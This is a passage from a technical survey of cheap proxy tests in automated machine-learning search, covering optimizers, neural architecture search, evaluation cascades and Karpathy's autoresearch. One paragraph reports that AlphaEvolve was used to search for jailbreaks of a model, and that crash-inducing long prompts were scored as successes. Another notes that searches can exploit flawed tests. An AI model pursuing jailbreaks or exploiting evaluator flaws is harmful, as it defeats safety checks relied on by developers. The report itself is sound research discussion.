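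This partly explains why the original study was more favourable to Lion. Its smaller language models used batches of 262,000 tokens and raised the learning rate over 10,000 steps, close to the conditions in which Semenov's team found Lion at its best. But the studies disagree at around 700 million parameters, where the original study found Lion's advantage growing and Semenov's team found that it had disappeared. One reason may be that they used different texts.

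A smaller test in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured a speed-up of 1.07 for Lion over AdamW. Developers of leading language models don't seem to have adopted Lion. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed the 28 highest-scoring models on one index and found that every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Google has, however, used Lion in a model for search advertising.

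Lion therefore performs about as well as AdamW on language models, at least up to about 500 million parameters, and needs less memory. That is a respectable result for a program that evolved on networks with fewer than a million parameters, but the search did not find an optimizer that is reliably faster than AdamW. These later studies don't test the image tasks on which Lion did best.

The search could not have discovered Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that Wen and Hall's team found to be faster than AdamW. Muon applies a matrix version of Lion's sign step, treating each weight matrix as a whole instead of each weight separately. It relies on matrix multiplication, which wasn't among the functions available to the search, so a better proxy task or a longer funnel would not have helped.

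### How optimizer advantages change with model size and tuning

Several studies since 2025 have tested whether faster optimizers keep their advantage in larger models. The table gives speed-ups over AdamW for Muon and similar matrix-based methods.

| Study | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters | 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Qiu and colleagues, settings scaled correctly | about 1.4 at 0.19 billion | about 1.4 at 1.4 billion |
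| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with fixed weight sizes | – | 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion |

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by fixed rules as models grew. With the wrong rules, the optimizers' advantage quickly vanished. They point out that small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to about a 40 per cent difference in compute.

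In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training instead of using weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon gained 20 to 30 per cent with this change, but only about 10 per cent without it. They also report a lower loss than AdamW's at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for that comparison by hand. The shrinking advantage in the 2025 study therefore seems to be at least partly due to settings that suit small models better than large ones.

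A poorly tuned baseline can make almost any new optimizer look good. Wen and Hall's team took a recipe that many papers had used for AdamW, changed only its learning rate, and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW for many of the optimizers the team tested. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a version of Muon that varies its weight decay during training. With the same settings for both versions, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute to reach a given loss. When each was tuned separately, it needed 1.03 times as much.

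In Xin's experiments, the share of the advantage that remained after tuning rose with model size, from about 10 per cent at 1.9 million active parameters to 21 per cent at 15 million. This is weak evidence about large models, because the models were tiny and the two larger sizes had only one run per setting. But it does show that a real advantage can grow with size while the advantage measured without tuning shrinks.

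Programs had to beat a baseline to pass through the funnel, but the paper doesn't describe how well that baseline suited tasks B and C. If it was badly tuned, weak programs would pass. A good program could also fail if its constants suited task A and nobody adjusted them for the larger tasks.

Early stopping is also risky when the candidates are optimizers. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and Wen and Hall's team found that two optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as it fell. They recommend comparing only finished runs. In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested optimizers on language models of 60 million to a billion parameters and on image classifiers, and found that rankings changed with model size, context length and type of data.

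Comparing optimizers on equal training time instead of equal data can change which one wins. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data. With equal training time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in the implementation tested. The study also found that using one randomly chosen setting instead of the best one worsened performance by an average of 13.66 per cent for Muon and 7.52 per cent for AdamW. A search that tries each new optimizer with a single setting could easily reject one like Muon.

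## Neural architecture search with short training or none

Nobody knows how many good candidates the searches behind the Evolved Transformer or Lion rejected, because the rejects were never fully trained. In neural architecture search, which looks for the best arrangement of a network's layers and connections, researchers can find out because several teams have trained every network in a search space and published the accuracies. NAS-Bench-201 covers 15,625 small image classifiers, each trained on three datasets, and NAS-Bench-101 covers about 423,000. With such a table, a researcher can apply a test that takes little compute to every candidate and compare its ranking with the ranking by trained accuracy.

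Most neural architecture search methods design only a small module, called a cell, and stack copies of it to build the network. To save compute, they usually search on CIFAR-10 when the target task is ImageNet, and they train small networks for only a few epochs. Some methods score networks without training them.

### One recipe in two search spaces

EcoNAS, the study of shortened tests, trained 50 networks with about a quarter of the image resolution, a quarter of the channels and a tenth of the epochs. The resulting accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.87 with final accuracy. Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, applied the same recipe to all 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201, and the correlation was only 0.61. Training for more than 20 epochs lowered the correlation, apparently because the tiny networks overfitted. A milder reduction,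 with 16×16-pixel images, 8 channels and 15 epochs, reached about 0.8. Both studies used CIFAR-10, so even on the same dataset, a test that suits one set of architectures can be mediocre for another.

The recipe also saved less time than expected from its operation count. The whole 20-epoch test needs about a tenth of the operations in one full-size epoch, but on a GPU it took as long as five full-size epochs. That made it 40 times faster than a full run of 200 epochs, instead of 2,000 times faster.

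### Why short tests favour wide, shallow cells

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) examined the winning cells of five well-known searches. One was AmoebaNet, from the image-classifier search at Google Brain that trained each candidate for 25 epochs. A cell is a small graph in which each intermediate node processes the outputs of earlier nodes. Its depth is the number of connections on the longest path from input to output. Its width is roughly the number of intermediate nodes that read directly from the inputs, where a node that also reads from other intermediate nodes counts only in part.

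The winning cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. In the cell found by the ENAS search, all five intermediate nodes read only from the inputs, which gives the maximum width of 5 and the minimum depth of 2. AmoebaNet's cell was less extreme, with a width of 4 and a depth of 4.

To find out why, Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random, keeping the operations but changing which nodes they read from. They compared each original with up to 13 variants, nearly all of them narrower. The originals typically converged fastest and most steadily, and wider variants converged faster than narrower ones. Changing the operations while keeping the connections made almost no difference.

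In a wide cell, each weight matrix acts directly on the input, whereas in a deep cell the matrices multiply one another, so a small change to one can have a much larger effect. For simplified cells without non-linear steps, Shu and colleagues prove a bound on how abruptly the gradient can change. The bound for each matrix in the deepest cell equals the bound in the widest cell multiplied by the largest eigenvalues of all the matrices before it. If there are four earlier matrices and each can amplify its input by a factor of 1.5, the bound is $1.5^4$, or about 5, times larger. The bound on gradient noise also grows, so a deep cell is likely to train more slowly and less stably.

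All five searches scored candidates before they had converged. Some, such as ENAS and DARTS, trained shared weights alongside the search, which left little training for each candidate. Before convergence, a candidate that learns quickly scores higher than a slower one of equal final quality, so selection favours early speed as well as accuracy, as in the model of hurdles with an independent trait $E$.

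Fast convergence didn't guarantee higher accuracy. After up to 600 epochs, some rewired variants beat the original for every architecture except AmoebaNet. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the original and its 13 variants were all equally good, at least one variant would beat the original by chance 93 per cent of the time. The runs also left out the regularisation normally used with such networks, and most variants were no better than the originals.

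A second experiment did use regularisation. The team rewired all five winners to be as wide and shallow as possible and trained both versions to convergence:

| Dataset | Average error, original cells | Average error, widest cells | Cells that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.72% | 2.78% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.09% | 16.71% | 5 of 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 31.55% | 32.10% | 0 of 5 |

Extra width helped on one dataset and mostly hurt on the other two. No cell's error changed by as much as one percentage point, and the figures have no margins of error. The two experiments are good evidence that searches select for convergence speed, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost as a result. Finding that out would require rerunning a search with longer training and checking whether it selected a deeper cell.

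### Scoring an untrained network

A zero-cost score takes a few seconds to compute, usually from a single batch of data. Abdelfattah and colleagues took several from research on pruning, which removes unimportant weights from a network. One, called SNIP, adds up

$$\left|\theta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right|$$

over all the weights $\theta$. Each term estimates how much the loss $L$ would change without that weight. Another score, synflow, needs no data. It treats every weight as positive, feeds in ones and adds up the outputs to get a number $R$, then sums $\theta \, \partial R/\partial\theta$ over the weights.

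For example, a network might have one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 into the hidden units and 0.6 and 0.3 out of them. The first path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so $R$ is 0.42. Each path has two weights, and each weight's score equals the value of its path, so synflow is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84.

A third hidden unit with weights 0.5 and 0.4 adds a path whose weights multiply to 0.20, which raises synflow to 1.24. Every extra path raises the score, whether or not it helps with any task.

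The SNIP score depends on the data. Suppose the batch is one example with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error. The smaller network outputs 0.42, so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 in absolute value, and the SNIP score is 1.16 × 0.84 = 0.97. For the larger network, the slope is 0.76 in absolute value and the score is 0.76 × 1.24 = 0.94. SNIP therefore ranks the smaller network higher, whereas Synflow ranks the larger one higher.

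On NAS-Bench-201, the best of these scores did better than short training. For CIFAR-10, synflow's rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.74. A majority vote between synflow, SNIP and a third score, Jacobian covariance, reached 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the EcoNAS recipe. Jacobian covariance measures how differently an untrained network responds to different inputs. The results were much weaker in other search spaces:

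| Search space | SNIP | Synflow | Jacobian covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 (CIFAR-10) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| NAS-Bench-101 (CIFAR-10) | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| NAS-Bench-NLP (language) | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-ASR (speech) | −0.01 | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Even the sign of a correlation can differ between studies. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) also found lower correlations on NAS-Bench-101 than on NAS-Bench-201, but SNIP's correlation on NAS-Bench-101 was negative.

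A weak score can still be useful if it takes almost no compute. Abdelfattah and colleagues used zero-cost scores to guide the search and matched the best previous accuracy on NAS-Bench-101 four times faster. The normal model of hurdles makes this plausible. If the test takes no compute, the correlation is 0.37 and the top tenth of candidates pass, the search finds about three times as many 99th-percentile candidates per unit of compute as without the test.

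The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) also calculates correlations within the top 5 per cent of networks, because the order of the best ones matters most. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that only synflow ranked the top networks well in every search space they tested.

### What zero-cost scores track

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) computed 13 scores for about 45,000 networks across 28 combinations of search space and task. The scores included simple baselines such as the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations. The operation count and a score called nwot had the highest rank correlations overall. SNIP and a related score, GraSP, did well on NAS-Bench-201, but elsewhere they did worse on average than the parameter and operation counts. On some tasks, such as working out the layout of a room from an image, all the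 scores did badly on average.

Many of the more complicated scores turned out to be closely related to size. The table gives linear correlations with the number of parameters in two search spaces:

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
| Zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Nwot | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| SNIP | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Jacobian covariance | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Actual accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

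In NAS-Bench-301, zen-score and nwot rank networks in almost the same order as parameter count does. In NAS-Bench-101, larger networks are hardly more accurate, but most of the scores still rate them higher. A hurdle based on such a score would tend to reject small networks, including accurate ones. Many scores also rate convolutions higher than pooling, a simpler operation that summarises neighbouring values. Most give lower ratings to networks with skip connections, which pass a value on unchanged, although skip connections had little relation to accuracy.

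Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove these biases by dividing each score by $b + C$, where $b$ is the unwanted property, such as cell size, and $C$ is a constant. For synflow on CIFAR-100, reducing the bias towards larger cells from 0.57 to 0.35 raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Reducing it to almost zero lowered the correlation to 0.64, because larger cells were somewhat more accurate.

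They conclude that reducing bias improves the scores, but the gains were small. The best choice of $C$ raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.03 in two of five cases and left it unchanged in the other three. Choosing the best $C$ also requires knowing the true accuracies of some networks. Removing nwot's preference for convolutions in NAS-Bench-301 cut its correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03. The method is crude and may also remove useful information, but the result suggests that much of nwot's success on that benchmark came from this preference.

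### Combining scores, with and without a language model

White and colleagues report a growing view that zero-cost scores work best in combination. In one experiment on NAS-Bench-201, Krishnakumar and colleagues used 100 fully trained networks to train a model that predicts accuracy from a description of each network's connections. On 1,000 other networks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with actual accuracy. Adding the 13 zero-cost scores as inputs raised the correlation to 0.91, and a model given only the scores did equally well. Individual scores also perform best on this benchmark.

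*ZAPS* (2026) also combines zero-cost scores with a trained predictor, under a strict limit on how many networks the search may evaluate. It criticises simple majority votes for giving equal weight to scores that partly repeat one another.

*Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to write programs that combine four zero-cost scores, including nwot. For each program, a numerical optimiser tunes the constants on one set of networks with known accuracies. The program's fitness is how well it ranks a second set. Tuning the constants keeps the search from discarding a good formula because its constants were badly chosen, a risk that also affects searches for optimisers. The search keeps 20 programs and runs for up to 20 generations, so it tests at most 420.

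The measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last two search spaces contain networks like those from the DARTS and AmoebaNet searches.

| Search space | Parameter count | Synflow | Bi-EZP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS-Bench, varied connections (CIFAR-10) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| NATS-Bench, varied sizes (CIFAR-10) | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
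| DARTS | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

In the first row, Bi-EZP puts about 90 per cent of pairs in the right order and the parameter count 79 per cent. In the last row, the figures are 76 and 62 per cent. These are clear gains, but Bi-EZP learns from networks with known accuracies, which synflow and the parameter count don't use. On NATS-Bench it learned from 1,000 such networks, five times as many as each search by Krishnakumar and colleagues was allowed to train. In a new search space without a published table, someone would have to train those networks first. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is training-free only once the formula is finished.

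The extra training would be worthwhile if one formula worked across many datasets and sets of architectures. A formula discovered using CIFAR-10 accuracies scored 0.73 on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 0.78 for one discovered on that dataset. The loss is small, but the test changed only the images and kept the same set of architectures.

### Learning curves that cross

Early stopping wrongly rejects a candidate when its learning curve starts above another's and later crosses below it. Suppose that candidate A's error after $t$ epochs is $8 + 12/t$ per cent and candidate B's is $5 + 48/t$ per cent:

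| Epochs | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 53% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |
| 12 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 5.5% |

If only one candidate can continue, any cutoff before epoch 12 rejects B, the better one. Successive halving with cuts after 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs would reject B at the first cut.

A program could instead extrapolate the curves. Fitting the formula $a + b/t$ to the errors at epochs 2 and 4 gives the correct final errors, 8 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. But if noise raises B's measured error at epoch 4 from 17 to 19 per cent, the fit predicts a final error of 9 per cent and the program rejects B. Extrapolation also requires the right formula, which nobody knows in advance for a new kind of candidate.

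Yan and colleagues measured how often real learning curves depart from the usual shape, in which error falls steadily with diminishing returns. Their database, LCDB 1.1, plots error against the number of training examples rather than epochs, so it is most relevant to proxy tasks that use less data. Across 72 carefully chosen datasets, about 14 per cent of curves departed significantly from this shape. About 7 per cent ended significantly above an earlier low point, and 4 per cent rose to a peak before falling again.

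The rate varied by type of classifier, from 1.5 per cent for decision trees to 28 per cent for simple neural networks and 58 per cent for one kind of support vector machine. For the neural networks, standardising each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 largely solved the problem, while rescaling inputs to a fixed range didn't always help. A standard formula also fitted curves that rose at some point much less accurately, with a typical squared error more than ten times as large.

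The 14 per cent figure doesn't measure how often early stopping fails, because curves with the usual shape can cross, as A and B do, and a curve with an odd bump may never cross another. Yan and colleagues' result on crossing curves, mentioned earlier, came from a direct comparison of five classifiers whose curves often cross with five whose curves rarely do. In the second group, successive halving almost always picked the best classifier or the runner-up.

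### When one epoch is enough

The one-epoch rule for choosing hyperparameters, described earlier, trains 200 random settings for one epoch each and only the best three in full. Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023), in *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested it on a small network with full runs of 100 epochs. The rule took 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every setting in full, and the final error was similar. Successive halving used about four times as many epochs as the rule and did no better.

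The results in the appendix are more mixed. On 35 other datasets, with full runs of 50 epochs, the one-epoch rule was about 29 times faster than full training but never had a lower final loss. The difference was at most 0.01 on 16 of the datasets but larger on others. On a dataset about cars, for example, the loss was 1.01 with the one-epoch rule and 0.90 with full training. Successive halving was about 12 times faster than full training and matched its loss on that dataset.

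The 2024 follow-up by Egele and colleagues helps explain why one epoch is often enough. It tried such a wide range of settings, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 and networks of 1 to 20 layers, that many barely worked. On a few datasets, about 80 per cent of the settings did worse than a predictor that always gives the same answer. One epoch was enough to identify many of these poor settings.

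The rule also doesn't need to keep every good setting. Egele and colleagues found that on every dataset, some of the settings that finished best were already among the best after one epoch. Suppose 20 of the 200 settings are almost equally good. Only three can pass, so the rule falsely rejects at least 17 of the 20, but this does almost no harm if one gets through.

However, one epoch gives some candidates more weight updates than others. A network trained on batches of 8 examples gets eight times as many as one trained on batches of 64. The one-epoch rule may therefore favour small batches, which usually take longer to run. Egele and colleagues acknowledge that counting epochs ignores such differences in training time.

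These results don't contradict those of Shu and colleagues, because an early test that is good at removing failures can be bad at choosing between good candidates. Suppose differences in learning speed shift early errors by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), independently of the final errors. If the final errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might in a search that includes many broken settings, early and final errors have a correlation of

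$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 2^2}} = 0.995$$

If the standard deviation of the final errors is only 0.2 points, the correlation is 0.10. The errors of the five original cells that Shu and colleagues retrained were at least this close on CIFAR-10, ranging from 2.64 to 2.88 per cent. At that correlation, a hurdle that passes the top tenth keeps only about 15 per cent of the 99th-percentile candidates.

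The one-epoch experiments drew their settings from random search and used the early score only once, to choose three for full training. But an architecture search usually uses the score to choose which designs to build on, so a bias toward designs that learn quickly can accumulate.

The 2023 study included one architecture benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, and found that the best networks were already ahead of the bad ones after one epoch. But the benchmark's learning curves are predicted by a model, and Egele and colleagues later preferred real curves because such models make them smoother. One epoch may be enough to discard the bad networks in that search space, but choosing among the rest still takes longer training.

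## Language models as searchers: staged tests and five-minute training runs

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random. A language model can instead read the best programs so far and a description of the problem, then write a new program with a reasonable chance of working. The search then needs far fewer candidates, but evaluating them often still takes longer than writing them.

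### Fewer candidates and slower tests

*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* reports 1,890 working candidates for one of its two tasks, less than a tenth as many as a single run of the Lion search evaluated. The task was to design an equalizer, which corrects the distortion a radio signal picks up on its way to a receiver. The search took four days on 16 GPUs, or about 50 minutes of GPU time per working candidate, including failed attempts and the tuning of constants. The language model, GPT-5.5, cost about $2,500 per task, or $1.30 per working candidate.

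The system has two safeguards against false rejections. A poor implementation can make a good idea look bad, so the system gives every idea to several workers (copies of the language model that write and debug code separately). If each worker has an even chance of implementing a good idea properly, the idea fails half the time with one worker but only about 6 per cent of the time with four. The language model also checks whether each program follows the assigned idea, so that the search doesn't drop an idea that no worker actually tried.

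The paper warns that the search can overfit to the evaluator, including its simulated radio channels and the hardware on which it measures speed. It suggests adding a separate validation test, used only to identify overfitted algorithms so that the search stops refining them. This would probably help, but the test would act as a hurdle, so a long search could eventually overfit to it too, though more slowly than to a score it directly maximises.

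The other task was to find a receiver that works without reference signals. The search used one type of simulated channel, and the team then tested the chosen receiver on two held-out types. It matched a neural-network receiver on both, so it had not merely adapted to the channel used in the search.

### AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade

Many of these systems are modeled on AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, in which a database supplies good earlier programs, a language model writes a modified version, and a user-supplied evaluator scores it. The new program and its score then go into the database. AlphaEvolve runs evaluations in parallel because they are often the bottleneck. In one later application, a single evaluation could take up to 1,000 seconds.

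To avoid spending that long on every program, AlphaEvolve can use an evaluation cascade, which Composio's *AlphaEvolve* describes as a series of increasingly challenging tests. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* lays out three tiers:

1. **Validation** checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running its main logic.
2. **Verification** runs the program and tests whether its output is correct.
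3. **Evaluation** measures how well the program performs.

A program that fails an early tier skips the later, slower ones. Rejecting a program with a syntax error is safe but saves little compute, because the program would have crashed almost immediately in the full evaluation. Most of the savings have to come from rejecting programs that run but give poor results. If verification takes 10 seconds, full evaluation takes 1,000 seconds and half of the programs that run pass verification, the speed-up is 1/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2.

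Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends that verification return the share of tests passed instead of a pass or fail. A program that passes four tests out of five then scores higher than one that passes none, and the search can build on a good idea that still has a bug. But this also makes the verification score part of the search objective, so the search can favor programs that exploit flaws in the tests.

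These guides explain how to build a cascade but don't report how much compute it saves or how many good programs it rejects. An ablation in *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, compares ways of producing new candidates but doesn't test staged evaluation. The cascade is sensible engineering, but the case for it rests more on the general arithmetic of hurdles than on measurements.

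*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes problems that staging alone doesn't solve. The team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. After a small first run, scores on held-out data were typically worse than the scores the search had optimised, and the team had to find out why before starting a larger run. The scores were also noisy, and the team reduced the noise by evaluating each program with several random seeds.

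They also used AlphaEvolve to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. A longer or larger test with the same scoring rule would have passed these prompts too.

### Janus: a proxy that changes with the search

The fluorescent-protein search described earlier failed because its proxy stayed fixed while the candidates changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that a proxy has to keep up with the candidates the search is now producing. Their system, Janus, does this by evolving the proxies along with the candidates:

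1. A language model writes a new candidate, starting from programs that have already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several proxies, which are also short programs written by the language model, score the candidate and place it in a queue.
3. At regular intervals, Janus runs the real evaluation on the most promising candidate in the queue. It also gives some priority to candidates that are unusual or whose scores are uncertain.
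4. After a batch of real results, Janus refits the constants in the proxies, chooses the best proxies again and rescores the queue.
5. The language model regularly writes new proxies, which Janus tests on the real results collected so far.

Between batches, Janus adjusts how much it trusts each proxy on each type of candidate. Let $F_0$ be the proxy's score on past results, $g$ a measure of how well its recent recommendations did in real tests, and $n$ the number of those recommendations. The proxy's current credit is

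$$F = (1 - \alpha)F_0 + \alpha g, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 5 and a proxy looked excellent on past results ($F_0 = 0.9$), but its recommendations are now doing badly ($g = 0.1$). Its credit falls to 0.5 after five real tests and to 0.26 after 20. A proxy that the search has begun to exploit therefore loses influence fairly quickly.

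Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no proxies. They counted how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99 per cent of the final improvement made by the search without proxies:

| Design task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network traffic control | 222 | 100 |
| Optical component | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
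| Inventory of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction is 59 per cent. The two largest percentage reductions come from tasks where the simpler search needed fewer than 30 evaluations, so they amount to only 12 and 24 evaluations. All these counts are rough because each method had only three runs.

A proxy that learns from new results can still do worse than no proxy. A conventional statistical model, fitted to the real results of its own search, did worse in four of the five tasks. It scored candidates by the similarity of their code, and similar code can perform very differently.

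The clearest evidence for changing the proxies comes from a test of ranking. Liu and colleagues refitted an original proxy and an evolved one to the same real results, then used each to rank 40 later candidates. They scored each proxy on its top three picks, with 1 meaning the best possible three. Using the evolved proxy raised the score from 0.69 to 0.97 for battery charging, from 0 to 0.69 for network control, and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical component. Since both proxies were fitted to the same data, the gain came from better programs. The evolved battery proxy, for example, also used peak temperature and signs of wear.

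Another experiment supports choosing proxies by how well they find the top candidates. When Janus instead chose them by rank correlation across all candidates, the final improvement fell from 656 to 405 per cent on the optical component, but only from 6.0 to 5.8 per cent on network control.

Janus also partly guards against false rejections by periodically sending a new candidate straight to the real evaluation, skipping the proxies. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this saved a candidate that the proxies would have rejected.

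The "real" evaluations in these experiments are simulations. Battery candidates, for instance, ran in a simplified model, while testing a charging protocol on a physical cell takes about four days. The results show that Janus can reduce the number of these evaluations, but not that its designs work outside the simulator. None of the five tasks involves a learning algorithm.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

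In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the validation loss is lower than the best so far, and discards the edit otherwise. The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Garry's List points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can change the architecture and still get a fair comparison.

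Autoresearch has no hurdle. The five-minute run is the full evaluation, and its score is the search objective.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Garry's List describes a shorter run with 83 experiments and 15 improvements, and The New Guard describes a run on a smaller GPU with 33 experiments and 7 improvements.

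Some of these improvements are probably luck. Suppose that no change has any effect and every score is random noise around the same value. The $i$-th score is then the lowest so far with probability $1/i$, so in $n$ experiments after the baseline run, the agent keeps on average

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n+1} \frac{1}{i} \approx \ln(n + 1) - 0.42$$

useless changes.

| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Expected from noise alone |
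|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, two days | about 700 | about 20 | 6 |
| Garry's List | 83 | 15 | 4 |
| The New Guard | 33 | 7 | 3 |

In all three runs the agent kept more changes than noise alone would explain, although keeping seven where noise would explain three is weak evidence. The number of lucky changes could be lower, because harmful changes rarely pass, or higher, because each real improvement sets a new best score that neutral changes can beat by chance. One of the 15 changes in the shorter run, a 5 per cent warmup of the learning rate, did not help when Karpathy's agent retried it later.

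Testing the changes on a larger model gives better evidence. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent made its 20 changes on a 12-layer version of Karpathy's model nanochat. Karpathy then applied them all to a 24-layer version. The time needed to train the larger version to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures this time on eight GPUs, so the larger run used roughly 190 times as much compute as a five-minute run on one GPU. It also uses a different test, a combined score from 22 sets of questions and other tasks. The improvement therefore can't be due only to overfitting the validation text. But the 11 per cent is for all 20 changes together, so a few could be useless or slightly harmful at 24 layers. Both models are also small by current standards, and the gains of some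 optimizers shrank between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters.

In a second round, the agent also looked for ideas in another project's code and reduced the time further, to 1.65 hours. Karpathy expects large AI companies to use the same method with many agents, testing ideas on small models and promoting the best to "increasingly larger scales". The Lion team used the same funnel selection, which can wrongly reject good ideas.

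### What a fixed clock favours

A fixed time limit penalises slow candidates, which the step count in the Evolved Transformer search did not, but it also makes the result depend on the hardware. Suppose a change makes each training step 10 per cent more useful but 20 per cent slower on the GPU used in the search. Progress in five minutes falls to 1.1/1.2, or 92 per cent of what it was, and the agent discards the change. On a GPU where each step takes only 5 per cent longer, progress rises to 105 per cent and the agent keeps the change.

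A short clock also favours small models. In a common simplified model of training, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^a}, \qquad D = \frac{C}{6N}$$

Here $C$ is the available compute, and $E$, $A$, $B$ and $a$ are constants. A larger model reduces the middle term but leaves time to train on fewer tokens, which increases the last term. Loss is lowest at a model size proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. With 190 times as much compute, the best model would be about 14 times larger, so a search that can change the model's size will favor a model too small for a long run.

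User reports fit this. On a GPU with less memory, The New Guard's starting model had 11.5 million parameters instead of the standard 50.3 million, because extra training steps helped more than extra size. In Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), a deeper model scored worse than the baseline (1.147 bits per byte against 1.119), and the agent rejected it. Smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same time, improved the score twice. The deeper model may be a false rejection if the target is a run of several hours.

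Autoresearch does avoid one common fault of short tests, because each experiment is a complete small training run instead of the beginning of a long one, like the improved short test in the valley example. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) lists default settings that lower the learning rate to zero over the second half of the five minutes. Candidates that learn quickly still have an advantage, but those that start with large, noisy steps can recover before the agent measures the loss.

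Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a search in which two coding agents tried to reduce the number of steps, rather than the time, a small model needs to reach a set loss. They made about 10,000 runs, averaging 1.4 GPU-hours each, and reached the loss in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. A step count depends less on the hardware than training time does, but training takes longer overall if the new method makes each step more than 2 per cent slower.

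### A comparison with classical search

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered older methods of automated machine learning. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". Ferreira and colleagues tested autoresearch against classical methods for choosing hyperparameters. They tested each method three times, each time with 24 hours of five-minute training runs. Every test started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte. The classical methods could change only 14 numbers and options in the training script, while the code-editing agent could change anything in it.

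| Method | Best score (bits per byte) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
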